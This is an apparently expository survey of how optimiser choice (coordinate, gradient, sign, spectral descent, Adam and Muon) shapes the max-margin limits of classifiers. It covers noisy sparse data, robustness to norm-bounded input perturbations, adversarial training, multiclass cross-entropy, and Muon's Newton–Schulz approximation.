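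a‖w*‖_1 + √(n/a),

and it is smallest when a is of order (n/‖w*‖_1²)^(1/3). If the irrelevant weights also shift the score of a typical new input by about 1, they change its label when |w*·x| is below roughly 1/a. This happens with a probability of order 1/a, which is the rate in the theorem.

The l_1 bound of 9.4% in the earlier example does not apply here, because it assumed that w* scored at least 1 on every possible input, which kept all the data away from the boundary. Gaussian inputs can fall arbitrarily close to the boundary, so the margin of w* is likely to shrink as examples are added.

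### Wrong labels

Noise makes l_1 much worse. Suppose that a constant fraction of the training labels are wrong. With enough features the data are still separable, so the max-margin classifier fits the wrong labels too. Stojanovic and colleagues prove that the test error, measured against the correct labels, is then of order

1/√(log(d/n))

for p = 1. It does tend to zero as d/n grows, which nobody had shown before for l_1, but extremely slowly. Halving it means raising d/n to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 to 10^12. If d stays fixed, adding examples makes the error larger, because there are more wrong labels to fit with the same features.

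Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, found that a value of p slightly above 1 avoids most of this loss of accuracy. They use the same kind of data with one relevant feature. Their theorem bounds the squared distance between the learned and true directions, and the test error is proportional to the distance itself. The table applies their results to d = n², leaving out constants and logarithmic factors for p between 1 and 2.

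| p | Squared error in direction | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/log n | 1/√(log n) |
| 1.1 | at most n^(−1) | at most n^(−0.5) |
| 1.2 | at most n^(−0.6) | at most n^(−0.3) |
| 1.3 | at most n^(−0.15) | at most n^(−0.075) |
| 2 | does not shrink | approaches 50% |

The rate at p = 1.1 is the best that any method can achieve on this data, up to logarithmic factors.

Fitting a mislabelled example harms predictions on new data much more with p = 1 than with p = 2, because it uses one large weight rather than many small ones. Suppose a classifier has to raise the score of one such example by 1, using a million irrelevant Gaussian features. Under l_1, all the added weight goes on the example's largest feature, which has a size of about 5, so that weight is 0.2. Under l_2, the added weight spreads over all the features. On a new input, the added weights shift the score by a random amount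 whose standard deviation is their Euclidean length, which is about 0.2 for p = 1, 0.008 for p = 1.1 and 0.001 for p = 2.

Spreading weight over many features also dilutes the signal. For p above 1, the weights of the max-margin classifier are proportional to sign(u_i)|u_i|^(q−1), where u is the nearest hull point. The relevant feature should have a larger entry in u than any irrelevant one. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and the irrelevant entries, though small, are so numerous that together they outweigh the relevant one. At p = 1.1 the exponent is 10, so an irrelevant entry half as large as the relevant one receives about a thousandth of its weight. Donhauser and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a strong preference for simple classifiers and resistance to noise.

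The dataset size at which the advantage appears is unclear. The theorem requires p to be above 1 + κ/log(log d), where κ is an unspecified constant. With a million features, log(log d) is only 2.6, so p = 1.1 qualifies only if κ is below about 0.26. The constants in the bound also grow exponentially with q as p approaches 1. However, Donhauser and colleagues report that values of p between 1 and 2 did better than both p = 1 and p = 2 on synthetic and real data, so the advantage also appears in finite datasets.

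Choosing a good norm cannot remove all the error caused by fitting noise. Donhauser and colleagues prove that every classifier that fits all the noisy labels has a squared error in direction of at least a constant times n/d. The error therefore cannot tend to zero for any p if the number of features, d, is only a fixed multiple of the number of examples, n. Classifiers that limit the l_1 norm and leave some training examples misclassified can avoid this bound. For noisy sparse data, whether training continues until the classifier fits every label may therefore matter more than which norm the optimiser uses.

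All of these sparse results assume independent Gaussian features. Stojanovic and colleagues call this a major limitation. Their proofs need exact constants, which the available tools do not provide for other distributions. Liang and Sur give some evidence that the assumption matters less than it seems. They passed Gaussian inputs through a random layer of nonlinear functions and proved that, under certain conditions, the largest l_1 margin has the same limit as for suitably matched Gaussian features.

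### Experiments with different norms

Tsilivis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data using coordinate descent and gradient descent, then compared the gap between training and test accuracy. The two methods generalised about equally well when the inputs were not attacked.

Sun and colleagues made the most detailed comparison on images. They used mirror descent, which has the same limit as steepest descent on linear classifiers but follows a different path. They trained four neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until the networks fitted all the training images. They also trained two networks on ImageNet, which is much larger. The table gives the percentage of held-out images classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.37.

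| p | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | CIFAR-10, RegNetX-200mf | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 88.19 | 92.63 | 91.16 | 91.21 | 64.08 | 63.41 |
| 1.5 | 88.45 | 92.73 | 90.81 | 90.91 | 65.14 | 65.75 |
| 2 | 90.15 | 93.90 | 91.97 | 92.75 | 66.76 | 67.91 |
| 3 | **90.85** | **94.01** | **93.23** | **94.07** | **67.67** | **69.74** |
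| 6 | 89.47 | 93.87 | 92.84 | 93.03 | 66.69 | 67.05 |
| 10 | 88.78 | 93.55 | 92.60 | 92.97 | 65.10 | 62.32 |

The best value is p = 3 in every column. Its lead over ordinary gradient descent (p = 2) is more than a percentage point for MobileNet and RegNet on CIFAR-10, but only 0.11 points for ResNet-18, which is within the variation between runs. The ImageNet figures come from single runs. Those networks reached only about 75% training accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about how to choose among classifiers that fit all the data.

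The norm affected the weights as expected. With p = 1.1, most weights in the CIFAR-10 networks were close to zero, and with p = 10, the largest weight was smaller than with any other p tested. But the networks with many near-zero weights were less accurate. This does not contradict the theory for sparse classifiers, since nothing suggests that a good image classifier of this kind has only a few relevant weights, and CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels.

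There are also two reasons to doubt that the table compares the norms' limits. The first is that mirror descent converges slowly when p is small. In the linear experiment with 15 points, Sun and colleagues also tried p = 1.5, and that run ended with a slightly larger l_1.1 margin than the p = 1.1 run. In a repeat with new data, the p = 1.5 run's l_1.1 margin was 22% larger. If mirror descent with p = 1.1 is still far from its limit on 15 points after hundreds of thousands of steps, it may be even further away in a deep network.

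The other is the step size. Sun and colleagues used the same schedule for every p, with a maximum of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but the same η does not mean the same movement. A short mirror-descent step changes weight w_i by about

η|g_i| |w_i|^(2−p)/(p − 1).

A weight of size 0.01 moves by 50η|g_i| at p = 3, η|g_i| at p = 2 and 0.16η|g_i| at p = 1.1, so with the same gradient it moves about 300 times as far at p = 3 as at p = 1.1. Some of the differences in accuracy could therefore come from how fast the networks trained. Repeating the comparison with a separately tuned step size for each p would show how much.

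## Which norm gives a classifier that resists perturbed inputs?

So far, new inputs have come from the same source as the training data. But an attacker can take an input that the classifier labels correctly and alter it slightly until the label changes. In the usual model, the attacker knows the weights and can add to each input any vector whose l_s norm is at most ε. (This ε limits the size of the attack and is unrelated to the stability constant in Adam.) When s = infinity, the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, which in an image means a faint change to every pixel. When s = 1, the absolute changes to all the features can add up to at most ε.

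The best attack on a linear classifier has the same form as a steepest-descent step, with the weights in place of the gradient. If the perturbation has l_s norm at most ε, then by the definition of the dual norm the attacker can lower an example's score by at most ε‖w‖_(s*), where 1/s + 1/s* = 1. To reach this bound under l_infinity, the attacker changes every feature by ε, against the sign of its weight. Under l_1, it is enough to change the feature with the largest absolute weight by ε, again against the sign of that weight.

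### What ordinary training protects against

The l_p margin is the smallest l_q distance from a training example to the decision boundary, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so a perturbation with a smaller l_q norm cannot change the label assigned to any training example. Steepest descent under l_p maximises this margin, and so maximises the size of the l_q attack that every training example withstands. Coordinate descent (p = 1) therefore protects the training examples best against l_infinity attacks, gradient descent (p = 2) against l_2 attacks and sign descent (p = infinity) against l_1 attacks.

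Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, drew this conclusion by combining the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues with an older result from robust optimisation. The approach is appealing because it protects the classifier without the extra computation of generating attacks. The choice of optimiser can greatly change how large a perturbation an attacker needs. On the earlier example (10, 1, …, 1) with 101 features, an l_infinity attacker needs ε = 10 against coordinate descent's classifier but only 1.09 against sign descent's.

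Faghri and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic separable data with more features than examples. They attacked the training points with increasing ε and recorded the largest ε at which each classifier still made no errors. For each of the three attacks, classifiers trained with the predicted optimiser withstood the largest ε, as did those trained with an explicit penalty on the corresponding norm of the weights. The differences between optimisers grew with the ratio of features to examples.

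The result assumes a classifier without an intercept. To include one, Faghri and colleagues suggest either appending a 1 to every input or subtracting the mean of the inputs before training. The two methods can produce classifiers that differ in robustness. For the positive example (4, 1) and the negative example (−1, −2), coordinate descent's classifier withstands l_infinity attacks of size up to 1.75 with an appended 1. With the mean subtracted instead, it withstands attacks of size up to 2.5, the most possible for any linear classifier with an intercept on these examples.

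### Why new inputs get less protection

Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the area around the training points. New inputs can lie much closer to the boundary. With 100 examples and 10,000 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the l_2 max-margin classifier keeps every training point at a distance of about 10 from the boundary. For a new input, w·x/‖w‖_2 is a standard Gaussian, so the distance to the boundary averages only 0.8. Dividing by ‖w‖_1 instead of ‖w‖_2 gives the l_infinity distances, which are about 0.125 for the training points and 0.01 on average for a new input. Changing each feature by 1% of its standard deviation can therefore often flip the predicted label of a new input.

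The robust error is the chance that a new input is either misclassified already or close enough to the boundary for the attacker to flip it. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, accordingly split it into the ordinary test error and a boundary error. For these Gaussian inputs, an attack shifts the score by

ε‖w‖_(s*)/‖w‖_2

standard deviations. If two classifiers have the same ordinary accuracy, the one with the smaller shift has the smaller boundary error. For an l_infinity attack, the ratio ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 is 1 when a single weight is nonzero and √d when all d weights have equal size. Sparse weights thus limit the damage on new inputs too, provided that the sparse classifier is accurate in the first place.

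### Training on attacked examples

The most common defence is adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst allowed perturbation of each training input. Normally this means searching for an attack on every example before each step. For a linear classifier the answer is already known, because the attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖_(s*). With the exponential loss, the worst-case loss is

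L_ε(w) = Σ e^(−w·z_i + ε‖w‖_(s*)) = e^(ε‖w‖_(s*)) L(w).

For a linear classifier with exponential loss, the logarithm of the worst-case loss under perturbations of l_s norm at most ε is log L(w) + ε‖w‖_(s*), where L(w) is the loss on unperturbed inputs. The attack therefore acts like a penalty on the weights, measured in the dual of the norm that bounds the perturbation.

Define the robust margin of w as its smallest score after the attack, divided by its l_p norm:

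min_i (w·z_i − ε‖w‖_(s*)) / ‖w‖_p.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that steepest descent under l_p on the worst-case loss brings this margin to its maximum, γ_ε, from any starting point and for any pair of norms. The proof assumes infinitesimal descent steps and data that some w can separate even under attack, which means ε must be smaller than the largest l_(s*) margin.

The proof is the same as for ordinary training, except that it needs a new version of the duality lemma, ‖∇L_ε(w)‖_q ≥ γ_ε L_ε(w). Let v be the best classifier, with ‖v‖_p = 1. The attack replaces each z_i in the gradient with z_i − εh, where h is the gradient of ‖w‖_(s*). Since h has l_s norm at most 1, v·h is at most ‖v‖_(s*), so v·(z_i − εh) ≥ v·z_i − ε‖v‖_(s*) ≥ γ_ε for every i. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) had already proved the result for gradient descent with finite step sizes in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent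 based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*.

If the optimiser matches the attack, so that p = s*, the robust margin is the ordinary l_p margin minus ε. The same classifier then maximises it for every ε, so adversarial training does not change the classifier that training converges to. Otherwise, adversarial training moves the limit towards the classifier of the matching optimiser. For the points z1 = (4, 1) and z2 = (1, 2) and an l_infinity attack, the limits of b/a for weights (a, b) are as follows.

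| Attack size in training | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As long as both weights are positive, the l_∞ attack subtracts ε from each entry of z1 and z2. Gradient descent then finds the l_2 max-margin classifier of the shifted points. At ε = 0.5, the shifted points are (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and the solution is (1, 3). An l_1 attack moves the solution in the opposite direction, and at ε = 1 it reaches (1, 1), which is sign descent's classifier. An l_2 attack leaves the solution at (1, 2).

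### A mixture of two norms

There is another way to describe the limit. Scale each separator so that its smallest score is 1. Its robust margin is then (1 − ε‖w‖_(s*))/‖w‖_p, and since this cannot exceed γ_ε,

γ_ε‖w‖_p + ε‖w‖_(s*) ≥ 1,

with equality only for the classifiers that maximise the robust margin. Adversarial training therefore approaches the solution of

minimise ‖w‖_p + λ‖w‖_(s*) subject to w·z_i ≥ 1 for every i,

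with λ = ε/γ_ε. Li, Fang and colleagues pointed out this mixture of norms for gradient descent, and Tsilivis and colleagues for steepest descent in general.

As ε grows, γ_ε shrinks, so λ rises faster than ε, and the attacker's norm gradually replaces the optimiser's as the main influence on the classifier. For gradient descent on the two points under l_infinity attacks, λ is 0.13 at ε = 0.25, 2.0 at ε = 1.25 and 27 at ε = 1.7.

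Let ε* be the largest l_(s*) margin, which is 1.75 in this example. At ε*, the optimiser's norm no longer matters because hardly any classifiers are left to choose from. At ε = 1.5, a classifier labels both attacked points correctly if b/a is between 1 and 5. At ε = 1.75, only b/a = 3 remains, and both attacked points lie exactly on its boundary. In general, a classifier that withstands an attack of size ε* must have the largest possible l_(s*) margin, and its robust margin is zero whichever norm is in the denominator. If only one direction has that l_(s*) margin, the optimiser must select it under every norm.

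This describes the best classifiers at ε*, but training is not guaranteed to find them. The theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues, as printed, includes the case ε = ε*, but it fails there because the worst-case loss no longer tends to zero. On the two points with ε = 1.75, coordinate descent and gradient descent, both started from zero, raise only the first weight and stop at (0.366, 0), which withstands l_infinity attacks only up to size 1.

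### Choosing the attack size

Li, Fang and colleagues show that for ε above ε*, the worst-case loss has a single minimiser at finite weights. Adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit penalty on ‖w‖_(s*). On the two points, training against l_infinity attacks of size 2 gives w = (0.231, 0), which again withstands attacks only up to size 1. From ε = 2.5 upwards, the minimiser is w = 0, which assigns no labels. Training against attacks slightly too strong to resist can therefore give less protection than training against weaker ones.

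Faghri and colleagues object to adversarial training mainly because of this sensitivity. In their linear experiments, adversarial training found the most robust classifier only when they used the largest perturbation size ε that the data allowed, and anyone who doesn't know that size has to train many models to find it. Ordinary training with the matching optimiser needs no such search, and neither does an explicit penalty, which only has to be small. However, both methods try to protect every training point. This is a poor goal if the data are not separable or if a few mislabelled points make the largest margin tiny, and a fixed ε may then be more sensible.

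Even when adversarial training does not change the limit, it can reach that limit much faster. In ordinary training with a fixed step size, the weights grow only like (log t)/γ, where γ is the largest margin. When p = s*, the attack reduces the margin to γ − ε, so the weights must grow like (log t)/(γ − ε) to reduce the loss by the same amount. At ε = 0.99γ, the weight vector eventually becomes about 100 times as long as in ordinary training, so the early steps have correspondingly less influence on its direction.

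Li, Fang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for gradient descent under l_2 attacks. If T is the planned number of steps and ε is within about 1/√T of γ, the error in direction is also of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the data. To bring the direction within 0.01 of its limit, the bound requires a number of steps proportional to 10,000, compared with e^100, or about 10^43, in the bound for ordinary gradient descent. In a test on four points with ε = 0.95γ, 25,000 steps of adversarial training came much closer to the max-margin direction than ordinary training did. However, choosing ε this way requires knowing γ almost exactly beforehand, and an ε above γ leads to a finite minimiser instead.

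In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019) similarly conclude that gradient descent alone may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, while gradient steps on attacked examples need only polynomially many. They also find that adversarial training can be slow with a generic update rule. For attacks in other norms, Li, Fang and colleagues prove only the slow 1/log t rate at a fixed ε. Wang and colleagues later obtained faster rates for the mixed margin by extending their analysis of training as a game.

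### What an attack adds to the error bound

Classifiers often withstand attacks on their training data much better than attacks on new data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite an image classifier that labelled about 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. For linear classifiers, extending the ordinary margin bound to include the attack shows which norms widen this gap.

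The complexity now measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random signs σ_i when the attack has lowered every score. Compared with the ordinary complexity, the quantity to maximise contains one new term, −(ε/n)‖w‖_(s*) Σσ_i. This helps the fit only when the sum of the signs is negative. Since the sum has an average size of at most √n, the new term adds at most

(ε/(2√n)) × the largest ‖w‖_(s*) in the set.

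If the set consists of all w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, the largest ‖w‖_(s*) is W times the greater of 1 and d^(1/s* − 1/p). *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves this complexity bound for every attack norm. Yin and colleagues had earlier proved a similar one for l_infinity attacks. Both papers give lower bounds of the same order, so the complexity itself depends on d in this way.

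| Attack | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 1 | √d | d |
| l_2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| l_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend a p between 1 and s*, which avoids growth with d. For an l_infinity attack, this leaves only p = 1. Choosing p = 2 with 10,000 features would introduce growth by a factor of 100.

Tsilivis and colleagues point out, though, that these factors multiply W, which also depends on p. In the bound for the robust max-margin classifier, W is the l_p norm of a true classifier w* that scores at least 1 on every possible input even after the attack. The set of all w with ‖w‖_p ≤ ‖w*‖_p contains w*, so its largest l_(s*) norm is at least ‖w*‖_(s*), with equality when p = s*. The term the attack adds is therefore always smallest for the matching optimiser. Under l_infinity attacks, this term contains ‖w*‖_1 for coordinate descent and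 √d‖w*‖_2 for gradient descent, which are equal only when all the true weights have the same size.

### Sparse and dense data under attack

The norm that minimises the ordinary part of the bound may not minimise the added part. The next table adds the term for an l_infinity attack of size ε to the earlier factors for 10,000 features. Sparse means 10 nonzero entries of size 1, and dense means 10,000 such entries. Each factor multiplies 2/√n in the bound on the robust error.

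| True classifier | Inputs | Factor for p = 1 | Factor for p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Dense | 45 + 5ε | 316 + 158ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 45 + 5ε | 10 + 158ε |
| Dense | Dense | 44,500 + 5,000ε | 10,000 + 5,000ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 44,500 + 5,000ε | 316 + 5,000ε |

With a sparse classifier and dense inputs, l_1 has the smaller bound with or without an attack. When both are sparse, l_2 has the smaller bound without an attack, but l_1 does once ε exceeds about 0.23. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this second case the clearest example of a penalty for robustness, since the attack alone changes which norm has the smaller bound.

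l_2 is the better norm when the true classifier is dense and the inputs are sparse, even though the attack is in l_infinity. An input with 10 nonzero features has a score of at most 10, and the attack lowers that score by 10,000ε, so even the true classifier can withstand only attacks with ε below 0.001. At that size the added term is about 5 for both norms, so l_2 keeps its large advantage from the ordinary bound.

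When the inputs and the true classifier are both dense, Tsilivis and colleagues expect the two norms to perform similarly under attack, because the attack adds the same small amount to both bounds. The true classifier typically gives a score of about 100, so it can withstand an ε of only about 0.01, which adds 50 to factors of 10,000 and 44,500. For dense inputs, the √d in the added term matters less than it appears to, because their l_2 norm is already √d without an attack.

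### Experiments with linear classifiers

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these four cases with 512 features. They labelled random inputs with a random true classifier, and the inputs and the classifier each had either about 4 or about 512 nonzero entries. They trained with coordinate descent and gradient descent from a zero initialisation, on 64 to 1,024 examples. For every training set, they first ran ordinary coordinate descent for 100,000 steps to estimate ε*, then repeated the training against l_infinity attacks of various sizes below that estimate. They measured the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) under the same attack as in training.

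| True classifier | Inputs | Without an attack | With an l_infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | similar gaps | coordinate descent much better with few examples |
| Sparse | Dense | coordinate descent better | its lead grows |
| Dense | Sparse | gradient descent better | gradient descent can stay ahead |

The most striking result came from the dense case, where the two methods' gaps under attack differed by more than 20 percentage points when there were few training examples. For the sparse classifier with dense inputs, coordinate descent's lead was larger at a quarter of ε* than without an attack. Averaged over training set sizes, its lead first grew with ε, then shrank as ε approached ε*, where both methods have the same best classifier.

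The bound gave l_2 a slight advantage on dense data, so it did not predict the 20-point difference. This is probably because the bound depends on the norms of the true classifier, while the damage from an attack depends on the learned weights. After ordinary training on 64 examples, the l_1 max-margin classifier has at most 64 nonzero weights, so ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 is at most 8. The l_2 classifier spreads its weight over all 512 features, and its ratio is about 18. An attack of size 0.05 can therefore shift a new score by up to 0.4 standard deviations for the l_1 classifier and 0.9 for the l_2 classifier, which puts up to 31% and about 63% of new inputs, respectively, within reach of the boundary. Adversarial training lowers the ratio for gradient descent, but may lower it only partly when ε is well below ε*.

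Better protection against attacks can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. On the dense data, after training at half of ε*, gradient descent had a smaller generalisation gap than coordinate descent on unaltered inputs but a larger one on attacked inputs. A user who expects few attacks might prefer gradient descent here, even though its norm does not match the attack.

The runs also stopped before either method was sure to be near its limit. Tsilivis and colleagues ended training when the worst-case loss fell to 0.001, or after 200,000 steps. At a loss of 0.001, the theory for infinitesimal steps guarantees only 62% of the largest robust margin with 64 examples and 50% with 1,024. They also found coordinate descent hard to run against large attacks. The experiment therefore compares two optimisers at the same loss, as a practitioner would, but is weaker evidence about the max-margin classifiers.

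Yin and colleagues tested the advice to keep the l_1 norm small by training linear classifiers against l_infinity attacks, with an explicit l_1 penalty, on 1,000 random MNIST images of handwritten digits. The penalty reduced the robust generalisation error, and the gap between training and test accuracy under attack widened as the number of features increased. Both findings agree with the bound, although a penalty of noticeable strength does more than choose among classifiers that fit all the training data.

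### Exact errors under attack

Because the bounds are loose, Vilucchio and colleagues calculated the robust error exactly in the same kind of limit that Montanari and colleagues used, where the features are independent Gaussians and n and d grow at a fixed ratio. Two of the researchers also worked on the previous experiments. They scaled the attack so that the change in a score stays comparable to the score itself. For l_infinity, this means changing each feature by order 1/√d. The classifier minimises the worst-case loss plus a penalty on ‖w‖_p^p, whose strength is tuned to give the lowest error. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the formulas.

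Under l_infinity attacks, the l_1 penalty gave a lower robust error than the l_2 and l_3 penalties when examples were scarce. Its advantage over l_2 was greatest for strong attacks and small n/d. The advantage came from the boundary error, which tends to zero as n/d does for p = 1, but not for p = 2 or 3. This fits the explanation by sparsity. A classifier with at most n nonzero weights has a ratio ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 of at most √n, so an attack of order 1/√d shifts its scores by at most about √(n/d) standard deviations.

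The best norm depends on the strength of the attack. With as many examples as features, the best p moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the l_infinity attack grew stronger. Without an attack, the usual default of p = 2 suits Gaussian data of this kind, and a strong attack favours p = 1. For attacks in between, some p between 1 and 2 had a lower robust error than either. Matching the dual of the attack's norm (here p = 1) therefore works best when the attack is strong and data is scarce.

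Vilucchio and colleagues also consider attackers who can alter some features more easily than others. They measure the attack by a quadratic norm, (v·Σv)^(1/2), whose dual uses the inverse matrix Σ^(−1). Penalising the weights in this dual norm gave the lowest robust error among the penalties they compared, and its advantage grew with ε. Gradient descent can favour the same kind of weights without a penalty if the inputs are suitably rescaled, because it is then steepest descent under a quadratic norm. If an attacker can easily change one feature, dividing that feature by a large constant before training makes gradient descent rely on it less.

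These results are for penalties set to the best strength, but running an optimiser to its limit corresponds to shrinking the penalty to zero. Stopping early acts somewhat like keeping the penalty, though steepest descent generally follows a different path from the penalised solutions. The smooth change in the best p is therefore good evidence about which norm of the weights to keep small, but weaker evidence about which optimiser to run until it fits every attacked example.

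## What changes with many classes and with neural networks?

Every classifier so far has had two labels and a single weight vector. With k classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score among w_1·x, …, w_k·x. These vectors form the rows of a matrix W, whose length can be measured in ways that have no counterpart for a vector. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, and the same optimiser can then favour a different kind of classifier.

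### Norms and margins for matrices

W labels an input x correctly when the correct class y has a higher score than every other class c. The margin is the smallest such lead over all examples and all wrong classes, divided by a norm of W:

min (w_y − w_c)·x / ‖W‖.

An entrywise l_p norm treats W as one vector of kd numbers, while a Schatten l_p norm is the l_p norm of the list of W's singular values. W is a sum of terms σ_j u_j v_jᵀ, where the u_j are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v_j. W turns v_j into the direction u_j and stretches it by the singular value σ_j. The Schatten norm is called the nuclear norm at p = 1 and the spectral norm at p = infinity, where it is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. At p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm, which equals the entrywise l_2 norm.

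The dual of the Schatten norm with exponent p is the Schatten norm with exponent q, so the vector formula for the steepest-descent step extends to matrices. The step keeps the singular vectors u_j and v_j of the negative gradient and applies the vector formula to its singular values. For example, if the negative gradient has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), its singular values are 3 and 1, so the formula is applied to the vector (3, 1).

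| Norm of W | Rows of the normalised step | First-order decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Entrywise l_1 | (1, 0) and (0, 0), or (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 |
| Nuclear | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 3 |
| Frobenius | (0.63, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.63) | 3.16 |
| Spectral | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 |
| Entrywise l_infinity | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 6 |

Nuclear descent is the counterpart of coordinate descent, because it puts the whole step in the direction of the gradient's largest singular value. Spectral descent is the counterpart of sign descent, because it sets every positive singular value of the gradient to 1. Unlike coordinate and sign descent, nuclear and spectral descent give the same predictions when the inputs are rotated, because a rotation leaves singular values unchanged.

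With two classes, every Schatten norm gives the l_2 max-margin classifier. The label depends only on v = w_1 − w_2, which is Wᵀ times the vector (1, −1), so the l_2 length of v is at most √2 times the spectral norm of W. The same bound holds for every Schatten norm, since none is smaller than the spectral norm. Choosing w_1 = v/2 and w_2 = −v/2 attains the bound for all of them, because that matrix has only one nonzero singular value. For a given v, the smallest Schatten norm of W is therefore the l_2 length of v divided by √2. The norms can give different classifiers only if there are at least three classes or the inputs are themselves matrices.

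### Cross-entropy loss

The usual loss for many classes is cross-entropy,

log(1 + Σ e^(−(w_y − w_c)·x)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes c. With two classes this is the logistic loss. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that normalised steepest descent on this loss maximises the margin in its own norm, for every entrywise and every Schatten norm with p ≥ 1. With the full gradient and step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the gap to the largest margin is at most of order

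(log t + n)/√t.

The proof has the same structure as the one for two classes, but the duality lemma needs a substitute for the loss. Cross-entropy training turns the scores into probabilities, with each class's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Let P(W) be the probability that the classifier gives to wrong classes, averaged over the training examples. The inner product of the negative gradient with any matrix V is then an average of V's leads over the wrong classes, weighted by these probabilities. If V is the max-margin matrix with norm 1, every lead is at least γ, so the gradient's dual norm is at least γP(W). Fan and colleagues also show that

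1 − nL/2 ≤ P/L ≤ 1,

where L is the average loss. Late in training, P and L are therefore almost equal, and the lemma has its old form. The curvature bound needs little extra work. No entrywise or Schatten norm of a matrix exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so a bound that works for sign descent extends to the others.

Flattening W into a vector and treating the problem as binary gives the limit in the Schatten result if the loss is the sum of e^(−lead) over all pairs of an example and a wrong class, although Fan and colleagues argue that this approach cannot work. Each pair can count as one binary example in kd dimensions, and the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues allows any norm on that space, including Schatten norms. Cross-entropy needs a separate proof because it takes the logarithm of a sum over the wrong classes, so it does not split into one term per pair.

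For Adam with a stability constant of zero, Fan and colleagues prove convergence to the largest entrywise l_infinity margin. Their bound shrinks only like (log t)/t^(1/3) and contains a factor of d that the sign descent bound lacks. They regard this difference as a gap in the theory, although sign descent's margin also converged faster in their experiments. In a test with ten classes, 25 features and ten examples per class, spectral descent's weights aligned with the spectral max-margin matrix, and nuclear descent's aligned well with the nuclear one.

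### Muon and its approximations

Muon is spectral descent with momentum. In its ideal form, it averages recent gradients into a matrix M, writes M = UΣVᵀ with the singular values on the diagonal of Σ, and moves W by −ηUVᵀ. Computing this decomposition at every step is expensive for large matrices. Practical Muon therefore approximates UVᵀ with Newton–Schulz iterations, which require only matrix multiplications. It divides M by ‖M‖_F + ε, where ε is a stability constant with a default of 10^(−7). This brings every singular value below 1. It then applies a polynomial to the matrix five times, and each application changes a singular value s into

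f(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

while leaving the singular directions alone. The aim is to bring all the singular values close to 1. They do not settle there, since f(1) is about 0.70 and f(0.70) is about 1.11. A simpler cubic polynomial, 1.5s − 0.5s³, does converge to 1 from every s between 0 and 1, but it lifts small singular values more slowly.

These shortcuts change the limit. *From Spectral to Frobenius*, published in October 2026, proves that on separable data with two labels and matrix inputs, Muon with a fixed number of iterations and a positive ε approaches the Frobenius max-margin classifier. This is the limit of ordinary gradient descent. As with Adam, the gradient eventually falls far below ε. The normalised matrix is then close to M/ε, and its singular values are tiny. Near zero, the polynomial is almost linear, and five applications multiply every small singular value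 by 3.4445⁵ ≈ 485. Without momentum, the step is then

−(485η/ε) × gradient,

plus an error proportional to the square of the gradient's norm. These errors have a finite sum over the whole of training. Muon's weights therefore stay within a bounded distance of those from gradient descent, and since both grow without limit, they end in the same direction. For the logistic loss, the theorem extends to the kinds of momentum that Muon uses.

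A positive ε makes training converge to the Frobenius solution, but setting ε to zero does not guarantee convergence to the spectral one. For a single positive example whose input is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the score is 2w_11 + w_22. The ratio w_11/w_22 is 2 in the Frobenius solution and 1 in the spectral solution. When training starts from zero, the ratio converges as follows.

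| Method | ε | Limit of w_11/w_22 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact UVᵀ | not needed | 1 |
| Five cubic iterations | 0 | 1.00002 |
| Five iterations of Muon's polynomial | 0 | 0.62 |
| Five iterations of either polynomial | positive | 2 |

In the third row, Muon's polynomial turns the singular values 0.89 and 0.45 into 0.69 and 1.11. It overshoots on the smaller value, so the classifier gives more weight to the weaker input and maximises neither margin. More iterations do not fix this, because the output keeps fluctuating. But with the cubic polynomial and suitable step sizes, the margin approaches the largest spectral margin as the number of iterations per step grows.

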